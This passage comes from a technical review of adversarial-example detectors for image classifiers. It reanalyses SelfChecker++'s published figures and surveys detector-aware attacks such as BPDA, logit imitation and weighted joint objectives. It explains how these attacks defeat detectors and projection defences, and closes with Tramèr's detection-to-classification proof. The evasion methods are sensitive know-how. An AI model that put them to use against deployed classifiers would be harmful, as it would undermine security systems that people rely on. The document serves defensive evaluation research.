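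Xiao and colleagues point out that good advice is harder to produce than a good alarm. For an alarm, most of the selected layers only have to disagree with the prediction, while for correct advice they have to agree on the true class. The researchers attribute the loss on CIFAR-100 to having 100 classes to choose from and only 100 validation images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In their experience, advice helps when there are more than 200 validation images per class.

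### The averages under attack

The 2022 tests mixed clean images with images from four attacks: RobOT, ADAPT, FGSM and PGD. They compared the base model alone, SelfChecker's advice based on the layers, SelfChecker++'s advice based on a generated image, and a version that replaced every input with a generated image, even when there was no alarm. Each row for a dataset is an average over the four attacks.

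| Dataset | Base model | SelfChecker | SelfChecker++ | Every input replaced | Gain from SelfChecker++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.6% | 54.5% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 32.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46.3% | 48.8% | 67.7% | 65.2% | 21.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 50.2% | 57.1% | 27.2% | 8.9 points |
| Average | 48.68% | 51.20% | 69.57% | 55.27% | 20.89 points |

The "20.89%" gain reported in the abstract is a difference in percentage points. Relative to the base model's 48.68%, it is an increase of about 43%. The gain varies from 39.07 points for ADAPT on MNIST to 7.90 points for RobOT on CIFAR-10.

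SelfChecker and SelfChecker++ use the same alarm, so the difference between them comes from the advice. Across the twelve tests, SelfChecker's advice was right for only about 12% of the true alarms, which is close to the accuracy of guessing at random among the other nine classes. The figures support the view of Xiao and colleagues that the layers' vote is unstable under attack. The layers could often be used to detect a wrong answer, but they contained little usable information about the right one.

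The alarm's contribution to SelfChecker++ depends on the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, using generated images only after an alarm was 2.5 points better than using them for every input. On CIFAR-10, it was nearly 30 points better, because the base model classified only about 27% of the generated images correctly. CIFAR-10's varied photographs of animals and vehicles are harder for a generator to reproduce than the simple shapes of digits.

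### Why the base model scores near 50%

The same networks classify between 92% and 99% of ordinary test images correctly, so their accuracy of around 48% in these tests reflects the mix of inputs. A network that gets 92.08% of clean images right and every attacked image wrong would score 46.0% on an equal mix of the two. The base model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to this, at 45.35% for RobOT and 45.30% for ADAPT.

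That about half of the inputs were attacks is an inference, but the reported F1 scores support it. If *w* is the share of inputs that the base model gets wrong, *T* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then the definition of F1 gives

*w* = F1·*F* / (2*T* − F1·(1 + *T* − *F*)).

For RobOT on CIFAR-10, the reported values of *T* = 76.08%, *F* = 3.75% and F1 = 84.91% imply that the base model got about 54.6% of the inputs wrong. Its accuracy implies 54.65%. The alarm rates and accuracies of all twelve tests are consistent with 4,000 inputs per test. For the RobOT test, that means 1,814 right predictions and 2,186 wrong ones, with 1,663 true alarms and 68 false ones.

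Unlike *T* and *F*, advice accuracy depends on this mixture, and a defender cannot choose the attack share.

### Where the gain comes from

Advice can change accuracy in only two ways. It can correct a wrong prediction that set off an alarm, or spoil a right one that did. The gain is therefore

gain = *w*·*T*·*a* − (1 − *w*)·*F*·*b*,

where *a* is the share of true alarms for which the advice is right, and *b* is the share of false alarms for which it is wrong. SelfChecker's advice always has *b* = 1. SelfChecker++ can do better, because the base model may give the generated image the same label as the original.

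For RobOT on CIFAR-10, advice raised the number of right answers from 1,814 to 2,130, a gain of 316. The advice corrected between 316 and 384 of the 1,663 detected mistakes (19% to 23%), depending on how many of the 68 false alarms replaced a right answer with a wrong one. For more than three-quarters of the detected mistakes, the advised answer was also wrong.

The same calculation gives success rates between 21% and 31% for the other three attacks on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the rate was between 32% and 41% for FGSM and between 56% and 75% for the other attacks. For RobOT on MNIST, it was 81% to 83%. Detection rates for RobOT were almost the same on Fashion-MNIST (77%) and CIFAR-10 (76%), but the gains were 22.5 points on Fashion-MNIST and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. The difference in gains comes almost entirely from the quality of the advice.

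### The gain at lower attack shares

The formula can also estimate the effect of the same system where attacks are less common. The estimate below keeps the detection and false-positive rates from the RobOT test on CIFAR-10. It assumes that the base model classifies 92.08% of clean images correctly and misclassifies every adversarial image.

The 2022 paper doesn't give the accuracy of SelfChecker++'s advice on false alarms, so the estimate also uses an assumed value of 30%, slightly above the 25% to 29% accuracy of the version that replaced every CIFAR-10 input. With that value, the advice must have been right for 21.9% of the true alarms to produce the reported gain.

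The base model also makes ordinary mistakes, and the advice may correct these more or less often than it corrects attacks. The table gives the change in accuracy for a more favourable case, in which SelfChecker++ detects and corrects ordinary mistakes as often as attacks, and a less favourable one, in which it never corrects ordinary mistakes.

| Attack share | Ordinary mistakes corrected as often as attacks | Ordinary mistakes never corrected |
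|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.8 points | +7.1 points |
| 20% | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| 10% | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| 5% | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| 1% | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| 0% | −1.1 | −2.4 |

The gain disappears when attacks make up about 6% of images in the favourable case and 13% in the other. At 1%, the advice lowers accuracy in both cases, because there are about 99 clean images for every attack, and even a false-positive rate under 4% makes more answers wrong than the advice corrects.

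This result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate were the 0.64% measured in the ordinary tests and the detection rate stayed the same, the less favourable case would break even if about 2.4% of inputs were attacks, and the favourable case would show a small gain even without attacks.

The break-even point would be much lower for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, because SelfChecker++ raised false alarms on less than 1% of correct MNIST predictions and its advice was usually right. But three of the four MNIST results have a different problem.

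### Three results above the possible maximum

SelfChecker++ cannot correct a mistake that sets off no alarm. Even if its advice were always right, its accuracy could not exceed the base model's accuracy plus the share of inputs that were both wrong and detected:

advice accuracy ≤ (1 − *w*) + *w*·*T*.

Nine of the twelve reported results stay below this ceiling. Three of the MNIST results exceed it:

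| Attack on MNIST | Right before advice | Mistakes detected | Highest possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobOT | 2,019 | 1,107 | 78.15% | 72.98% |
| ADAPT | 1,971 | 1,491 | 86.55% | 88.35% |
| FGSM | 2,146 | 1,193 | 83.48% | 85.13% |
| PGD | 2,122 | 748 | 71.75% | 89.20% |

The largest difference is for PGD. To reach the reported accuracy, SelfChecker++ would have had to give 1,446 more right answers than the base model, but at the reported detection rate of 39.83% it would have detected only 748 mistakes to correct. It would have needed to detect at least 77% of the mistakes. For ADAPT and FGSM, the required detection rates are only about 3.5 points higher than the reported ones.

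Rounding cannot explain differences this large. The alarm and advice results also seem to come from the same inputs, since the base model's accuracy matches the share of mistakes implied by F1. The researchers may have run the alarm at a more sensitive setting when they measured advice accuracy, or they may have used the provisional alarms, before the boosting step cancelled some of them. Someone may also have copied a few figures from the wrong run. We cannot tell from the published numbers which explanation is correct.

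The abstract of the accepted journal version gives the same averages, a 70.09% detection rate and a gain of 20.89 points. Xiao and colleagues have released their code, so a new run that records the alarm and the advice for each input could settle the question.

The discrepancy affects the MNIST results more than the overall average. Lowering the three figures to their ceilings, which assumes perfect advice in those tests, would reduce the average gain from 20.89 to about 19.1 points. If the advice were instead right as often as it was for RobOT on MNIST, the average gain would be about 18 points. The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 results would not change.

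### Replacing an answer or rejecting the input

Advice accuracy compares SelfChecker++ with a base model that has no alarm. A system with the same alarm could instead reject the input. The next table compares giving advice with rejecting the input for RobOT, using the 4,000 inputs of each test.

| Dataset | Response to an alarm | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reject | 2,004 | 874 | 1,122 |
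| MNIST | Replace | 2,919 | 1,081 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Reject | 1,774 | 474 | 1,752 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Replace | 2,814 | 1,186 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reject | 1,746 | 523 | 1,731 |
| CIFAR-10 | Replace | 2,130 | 1,870 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, replacement gives 384 more right answers than rejection but also 1,347 more wrong ones, or about 3.5 additional wrong answers for each additional right one. On MNIST, it gives 915 more right answers and 207 more wrong ones.

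Which response is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*k*. In these tests, replacement is the better choice if *k* is below about 4.4 on MNIST, 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.29 on CIFAR-10. In a security application, where a wrong answer is usually worse than a delay, the CIFAR-10 advice would rarely be worth using.

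But withholding an answer may also cause harm. A doctor can review a rejected medical image later, whereas a car has to do something at the next junction. Xiao and colleagues give driving as an example of where a small gain in accuracy is valuable, since a car makes tens of decisions a second. They could not test advice on driving, because their driving data had labels only for whether each situation was normal or anomalous, not for the correct action.

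*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a stop sign that an attacker has altered. A car that detects the attack and ignores the sign will drive through the junction. A car that stops after every alarm may stop in a dangerous place, for example if the altered sign was originally a speed limit, so the car needs to know what the sign was before the attack.

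### Correcting an attack by attacking again

Morimoto and colleagues recover the original label by attacking the adversarial example a second time. Many attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so they leave the image just across the boundary from its true class. A small push away from the wrong class will then often return it to the right one. In the simplest version, the defender computes

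*x″* = *x′* + ε·sign(∇*L*(*x′*, *y′*)),

where *x′* is the suspicious image, *y′* is its current label, and *L* is the loss for that label. The defender increases ε until the label changes and takes the new label as the answer. The method needs no training, and the defender can use it after any detector.

To test the recovery method without a detector, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks for each combination of seven attack methods and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). It recovered the original label in at least 91% of cases for every combination. The second change to the image was usually tiny. For an iterative version of FGSM on CIFAR-10, the attack had changed the image by an average L2 distance of 0.27, and a further change of 0.0008 was enough to restore the original label.

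These attacks were much smaller than a typical budget allows. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than six times these attacks' average of 0.27. An attacker who used the full budget could move the image further from the boundary.

Correction was harder when attacks aimed at an unlikely class. When FGSM targeted the base model's second choice on CIFAR-10, the method recovered the true class in about 96% of cases. When FGSM targeted the fifth choice, the method recovered it in 12%. The average change to the image had risen from 1.1 to 9.2, and the second attack often moved the image into some other class. Correction worked better against iterative attacks, which reach the chosen class with smaller changes. When two of these attacks targeted the fifth choice, the method still recovered the true class in about 85% to 88% of cases.

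Morimoto and colleagues also combined their method with A²D ("attack as defense"), a detector that attacks each input and flags those whose label changes unusually easily. The results for CIFAR-10 depended on which attack A²D used. The attacked images came from four attack methods. The last column applies the gain formula, assuming that the base model alone gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong.

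| Attack used by the detector | Attacks detected | Attacked images classified correctly | Clean images classified correctly | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted label | 77.5% | 74.5% | 96.4% | 4.6% |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time | 95.3% | 90.4% | 85.7% | 13.7% |

The method corrected 96% of the Boundary Attack images that the detector caught. The researchers note that accuracy on attacked images cannot exceed the detection rate, and the same limit applies to SelfChecker++. All of their results with a detector are below this limit.

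The advice is far better than SelfChecker++'s on CIFAR-10, but the break-even attack share is not much lower. The second attack continues until the label changes, so a false alarm on a correctly classified input always replaces the right answer with a wrong one. If 1% of inputs were attacks, using the method with Boundary Attack as the detector would lower overall accuracy by about 2.8 points. With JSMA, which detects more attacks but raises more false alarms, the loss would be about 13 points.

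## What happens when the attack targets the detector

The detection rates and advice gains described so far come from attacks that try only to fool the base model. An attacker who knows about the checker looks for an altered input that the base model gets wrong and the checker accepts. Most detectors tested against such attacks fail almost completely. The few that partly succeed were trained against these attacks, protect a base model that already resists them, or judge many inputs together.

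### One objective with two goals

The usual detector-aware attack combines both goals in one quantity and searches for the change δ that makes it as small as possible. Yun and colleagues attacked their own detector by minimising

−*L*(*x* + δ, *y*) + λ·*S*(*x* + δ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε,

where *L* is the base model's loss for the true class *y* and *S* is the detector's suspicion score. The first term pushes the base model towards an error, and the second lowers the score. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

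The choice of λ can decide the outcome. Suppose that a detector flags scores above 6, and that the search can reach three altered versions of an image:

| Altered image | Loss | Suspicion score | Objective at λ = 0.25 | Objective at λ = 0.5 | Objective at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently misclassified | 6.0 | 12 | −3.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Narrowly misclassified | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
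| Still classified correctly | 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

At λ = 0.25, the search picks the confident error, which the detector flags. At λ = 1, it picks the image that the base model still classifies correctly. Of these values, only λ = 0.5 leads to the narrow error, which gets past both the base model and the detector. A tester who tried only λ = 1 would conclude that the system resisted the attack, even though a successful input existed.

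The two goals often conflict. On 1,000 successful PGD examples, Yun and colleagues compared the direction that increases the base model's error with the direction that lowers the part of their score based on rebuilding earlier layers. The median cosine between the two was −0.76, where −1 means opposite directions. This conflict makes the attacker's search harder, but some perturbation within the budget may still achieve both goals.

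### Why an attack can fail against a weak defence

A gradient-based search also needs a gradient that points toward adversarial examples. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe a defence as masking its gradients when the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but the gradient-based search doesn't find them.

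SelfChecker's vote stays constant until it jumps to another class, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The densities that determine the vote change smoothly, so an attacker can use their gradients to find which way to change the layer's values. In the earlier example of a layer with a single unit, a value of 0.65 gave a density of 0.86 for class 1 and 1.00 for class 6, so the layer voted for 6. Suppose an attacker wants it to vote for 1. Lowering the value to 0.64 halves the gap between the densities, from 0.14 to 0.07, but doesn't change the vote. At 0.60 the densities are 1.08 for class 1 and 0.83 for class 6, so the layer votes for 1.

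*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways around such obstacles. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence to compute its output but replaces the component that blocks the gradient with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If that component cleans up the image, its output resembles its input, so the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the component did nothing. If the defence uses random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation. When no useful gradient is available, the attacker can try many small changes to the input and keep those that help.

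### Ten detectors, then thirteen defences

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. When the attack targeted the detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten was a separate network trained to tell clean digits from attacked ones. It caught 98% of attacks that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". The extra class has the score

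(*Z*_D + 1) · (the classifier's highest logit),

where *Z*_D is the detector's output, positive when it flags the input. If the highest logit is 8 and *Z*_D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If *Z*_D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. An ordinary attack on the merged function that reaches one of the original classes has therefore fooled both networks. It succeeded every time, and the average L2 change it needed was only about 10% larger than without the detector. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%.

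By 2020, almost every new defence came with a test against an adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. For most, they reduced accuracy to that of an unprotected model. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an older defence. Others had optimised a loss that was a poor measure of success, so the attack could fail even if the optimisation worked perfectly.

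One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Ordinary adversarial examples tend to move back towards their true class when noise is added. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacked this detector on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. At one of the noise levels they tried, it caught 99.9% of ordinary attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The detector's designers had suggested that an attacker who knew about the noise would look for changes that still work under it. That attack lowered detection to 48.8%, which might have been mistaken for a partly successful defence.

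Hosseini and colleagues instead made the attacked image imitate normal ones. They recorded the average logits of ordinary images in each class, with and without noise, and minimised

0.25 · ||*f*(*x′*) − *h*ₜ|| + 0.75 · ||*f*(*x′* + noise) − *h′*ₜ||,

where *f* gives the logits, and *h*ₜ and *h′*ₜ are the two averages for the target class. Detection fell to 2.2%. The objective contains neither the detector's score nor its threshold, so this attacker needs to know only what the detector measures.

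### Attacking a projection

Among defenses that have faced this kind of attack, Defense-GAN is the most similar to SelfChecker++'s advice mechanism. It replaces each input with the closest image that a generator can produce. It searches for that image in many steps from random starting points, a process that is hard to differentiate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested Defense-GAN on MNIST in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

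"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" found adversarial examples among the outputs of Defense-GAN's own generator, so training a generator only on clean images doesn't ensure that the classifier will label all its outputs correctly. A perfect projection would return these adversarial images unchanged, and the classifier would still get them wrong. Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect, however, and it changed many of the images enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. A further attack using BPDA succeeded 45% of the time.

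That left Defense-GAN considerably more robust than most of the defences in this section, although this was on the easiest standard dataset. Part of the protection came from errors in the search, so a defender who improved the search would lose that part.

### Attacking a vote among layers

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence proposed in 2024, combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers, as SelfChecker does, but uses them to classify the image instead of raising an alarm. It first stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. A small classifier at each chosen layer then scores every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores in three steps:

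- Within each layer, it subtracts the highest score, so the layer's favourite class gets 0.
- For each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer gave it.
- For each class, it takes the third-highest of the resulting scores.

The rule is meant to stop one or two corrupted layers from deciding the answer. It also makes the gradient less informative, because each class's final score depends on only a few layers' scores, and a small change to the image can alter which layers those are.

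The defence's designers reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the published code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset within a budget of 8/255. Each of the last three rows adds something to the attack in the row above it:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
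| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Of the improvements on AutoAttack, generating the adversarial images on a copy that used a plain average instead of CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10 and nearly the largest on CIFAR-100. These images worked better against the full defence than images made against the defence itself. If CrossMax had supplied real robustness, they should have done little harm. Using the better of two attacks for each image lowered accuracy a little further, to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

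The defence also seemed robust because an unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced an image with cat features, as happens with many robust networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such images are not reliable evidence of robustness.

Attacks also need to be checked. In an earlier version of the evaluation, a bug measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times the permitted budget. One of the defence's designers found the error. In the corrected version, one script saves the attacked images and a separate one checks them against the original defence and data.

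### Training the checker against its own attacker

A designer can respond by training the checker to catch detector-aware attacks. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with a detector that reads logits. After they trained it on imitation attacks, it caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, but a new attack aimed at the retrained detector cut that to 1.7%. They then alternated many rounds of attack and retraining, and the final detector caught 2.9%.

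Vashagh and Razavi-Far had more success with their verifier, the second network that gives its own probability for the base model's answer. They compared it with four simpler detectors. The first two use only the base model's output, one taking its highest probability and the other computing an "energy" score from all the logits. The third uses a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores how the units vary together, and the fourth is a small classifier trained on activations. The researchers attacked each detector's own score using PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the bypass rate, averaged over three training runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

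| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Activation classifier | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack with a budget of 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUCs of the four simpler detectors fell to between 0.5% and 3%. Guessing gives 50%, and an AUC this far below that means the detectors almost always scored an attacked image as less suspicious than a clean one.

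The verifier let through just over half of the attacks, and this rate changed by less than one percentage point when the attacker used either of two other L∞ methods absent from the verifier's training. A single badly tuned attack is therefore a less likely explanation for the result, but all three methods search with gradients inside the same L∞ budget. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which is closer to what a security system needs, the verifier caught only 21.5% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

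Under the L2 attack, the protection nearly vanished on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The verifier had trained only on L∞ changes, and the L2 budget of 3.0 was well above 1.74, the largest L2 distance that the training budget of 8/255 allows on an image of 32 by 32 pixels. At STL-10's original size of 96 by 96 pixels, the largest distance is 5.2, so 3.0 is a comparatively small budget. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the images at that size, this could explain why the bypass rate on STL-10 was only 37.6%. The verifier took almost four times as long per image on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that they did.

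In an ablation on CIFAR-10, the verifier's advantage came from adaptive training, in which the verifier trains on attacks aimed at it. Attacks bypassed it 53.8% of the time with this training and 99.8% without it, so adding a second network gave almost no protection by itself and did no better than the simpler detectors. The verifier also receives the image itself, whereas Hosseini's detector received only the logits of an unprotected network, which an attacker can largely control. That may be why repeated retraining helped the verifier but not Hosseini's detector.

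The bypass rates cover only images that the base model classified correctly before the attack and assigned to the attacker's chosen wrong class after it. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong class the model outputs could try all nine and keep whichever one the verifier accepts, so the rates may understate the risk from such an attacker.

### A high score under a doubtful attack

The results for *GraphRectify*, which adapts a graph-based detector to a new base model, seem to contradict the ablation. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained its detector on ordinary PGD attacks, not on attacks aimed at the detector, yet its average AUC was 0.877 under four attacks that targeted the classifier and detector together. Those attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly classified 70.8% of inputs as clean or attacked.

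The results for the individual attacks cast doubt on how well they targeted the detector. The AUC was 0.836 for FGSM, which takes one step, 0.874 for PGD with 20 steps, and 0.912 for a related attack with 100 steps. A longer search ought to do at least as well as a single step, but the detector did better against the longer searches. Masked gradients may have hindered them. The attacks may also have been poorly balanced, because they all gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, so a long search can keep raising it instead of evading the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far list stronger adaptive attacks as future work. A test with several values of λ would show how much the 0.877 depends on the equal weighting.

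### Checking one layer against another under attack

Yun and colleagues attacked RLT, their combined score, in two ways. The first was Orthogonal-PGD, which removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other goal. The table gives system robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for RLT and five earlier detectors, with a base model that had no adversarial training:

| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.01, 50% false positives | ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
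|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.4% | 99.6% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 83.7% | 0.0% | 28.2% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| SID | 6.9% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Trapdoor | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, four of the six detectors provided no protection at the larger budget. RLT did best at that budget, but BEYOND did better than RLT at the smaller one. The 50% columns show how much robustness a system can appear to gain by rejecting half of its clean inputs.

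The second attack minimised the joint objective directly. RLT converts its scores into percentiles, a step whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Yun and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradient. They tried three values of λ at a budget of 8/255, first with the ordinary base model and then with one adversarially trained to classify attacked images correctly.

| λ | Ordinary, 5% false positives | Ordinary, 25% false positives | Adversarially trained, 5% false positives | Adversarially trained, 25% false positives |
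|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20.7% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| 0.50 | 22.6% | 51.2% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 0.25 | 23.4% | 54.3% | 93.6% | 95.4% |

This simpler attack lowered robust accuracy at 5% false positives to between 20.7% and 23.4%, compared with 33.7% under Orthogonal-PGD. Against ordinary attacks, the same detector had reached AUCs close to 100%. Any single attack gives only an upper limit on a system's robustness, and the limit falls when someone finds a better attack.

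A stronger attack may exist. In every column of the table, robust accuracy was lowest at λ = 1, the largest value tested, so the best value for the attacker could be higher. Yun and colleagues call for stronger optimisation, repeated restarts and query-based attacks. They ran one query-based attack, SimBA, which left RLT with a robust accuracy of 97.6%. But SimBA used only the classifier's output and did nothing to lower the detector's score, so its result can't show whether masked gradients are protecting the detector.

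The 93% result also counts only images that Yun and colleagues' base model classified correctly before the attack. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. If the trained model got 85.7% of clean images right (the figure for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier), then 93.4% of those would be about 80% of all images. Tramèr's stricter count would give an even lower figure.

Most of the improvement from about 22% to 93% came with the change of base model. The earlier detector BEYOND's reported robust accuracy was 19.5% with an ordinary base model and 93.2% with an adversarially trained one, both at 25% false positives. To measure what the detector adds, a tester would have to attack the adversarially trained model alone at the same strength.

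### Testing many inputs together

A defender can also look for attacks in a batch of inputs instead of judging each one separately. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent queries with a stock of clean images. Its test combines the difference in how widely the two groups' features spread with the difference in how each image's features vary when random noise is added to it. *USAD* sets the threshold by repeatedly mixing the two groups and redividing them at random, which keeps the false-alarm rate for clean batches at about 5%.

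They then attacked the test with a version of PGD that also reduces the measured differences, at a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. With ten queries, the spread measure alone caught every batch of ordinary PGD images but only 18.6% of batches from the attack aimed at it. The combined test caught 81.8% of such batches, and 99.8% with 20 queries. Evidence too weak to identify one adversarial image can add up over many. The combined statistic may also be harder for a gradient search to minimise than either part, so this result needs the same checks as the others.

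An attacker can respond by hiding a few adversarial inputs among many clean ones. When ten of the 50 images in a batch came from a standard PGD attack, the combined test raised an alarm for 35% of batches. An alarm doesn't identify which images are adversarial, so the test cannot replace a decision about each input.

### What this means for SelfChecker++

All four attacks in the SelfChecker++ tests target only the base model. Xiao and colleagues define an intentional attack as one that fools the model into a wrong decision, and don't require it to avoid the alarm. They therefore report no bypass rate or system robust accuracy against an attacker who knows about SelfChecker++. Their evidence doesn't support their description of transforming suspicious inputs as "making the model immune to adversarial attacks".

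The attack methods above suggest two ways to test SelfChecker++. Tramèr and colleagues found that an effective way to evade many detectors is to choose a real image from another class and alter the input until its features at some inner layer match that image's. If an attacker could match them at enough of the layers SelfChecker++ uses, it would infer from those layers the same wrong class that the base model predicts. The attacker could also replace the vote with each class's log density, which changes smoothly, and raise the density of the wrong class at each selected layer.

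Either attack might fail. Early-layer features stay close to the pixels, so a small budget may not move them far enough, and the boosting step adds a second set of layers and weights that the attack must get past. But the first vote requires only a majority, so the attacker doesn't need to succeed at every layer.

An attack that raises no alarm never reaches the generator, so the difficulty of attacking a projection would not protect the system. If an attack does raise the alarm, it can still succeed when the advice is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the advice was wrong for most detected mistakes, even though the attacks did not target the advice.

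### Attackers who know less

A common objection to these tests is that a real attacker may not know the detector exists, have its parameters, or use gradients at all. Apruzzese and colleagues make the last point in the title of their 2023 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". Yun and colleagues therefore report results for both detector-unaware and detector-aware attacks.

The usual answer in security is Kerckhoffs's principle, cited by Hosseini and colleagues, that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Secrets can leak, and the code for SelfChecker++ is already public. Keeping only the trained parameters secret offers limited protection. Carlini and Wagner report that they also broke the detectors without access to those parameters, by attacking substitutes they had trained themselves.

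Even an attacker who knows nothing about the detector can keep trying if the system lets people resubmit inputs. SelfChecker++ missed about 30% of the adversarial inputs in its tests. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of getting through, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of five attempts did. Attempts on the same image are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure could be lower. If the system also tells attackers when it has rejected an input, they can learn which kinds of change work.

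The objection does support a narrower claim, that a detection rate measured on similar attacks is a reasonable estimate of how many the system will catch when attackers use standard tools, have few attempts and don't know about the checker. The estimate no longer holds once attackers change their methods. Results from attacks designed without regard to the detector cannot support a claim of robustness to every change within a size limit, because that claim covers the inputs a better-informed attacker would find. SelfChecker's results on ordinary mistakes don't depend on assumptions about attackers, since nobody chose those inputs to avoid the alarm.

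## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

No test can try every possible change to an input within a size limit, so a claim to resist all of them is hard to check directly. Tramèr proved in 2021 that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, though the classifier would be far too slow to use. Researchers have tested robust classifiers for longer and more thoroughly than robust detectors, so they can check a new claim about a detector indirectly by comparing it with what the best classifiers achieve at ε/2.

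### From a detector to a classifier

By Tramèr's strict count, a detector is robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. The new classifier uses such a detector as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return its answer for that point.
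3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on a clean image *x*, and an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to reach *x̂*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, its answer is right, because *x̂* is within ε of *x*. If it rejects *x̂*, the search covers every point within ε/2 of *x̂*. These points include *x*, which the detector accepts, so the search will find an accepted point. Any accepted point *x′* that it finds is within ε/2 of *x̂* and therefore within ε of *x*. A robust detector never accepts a point that close to *x* with a wrong label, so the answer is right.

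An example with a single number as the input shows why the distance halves. The clean input is 10, its class is "cat", and ε is 4. The detector behaves like this:

| Input | Detector's output |
|---|---|
| 6 to just under 9 | Reject |
| 9 to 11 | Cat |
| Just over 11 to 14 | Reject |
| Over 14 | Dog |

If an attacker moves the input to 12, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 10 to 14, where the only accepted points lie between 10 and 11, and answers "cat". If the attacker moves the input to 13, the search runs from 11 to 15 and may find an accepted point above 14, in which case the classifier may answer "dog".

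The argument applies to each image separately, so if a detector is robust on 75% of images at 8/255, the classifier is robust on at least 75% at 4/255. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, because it returns the detector's label whenever the detector accepts the image.

The proof would fail if the detector could reject clean images without penalty, because the search might then find no accepted point, or only accepted points from another class.

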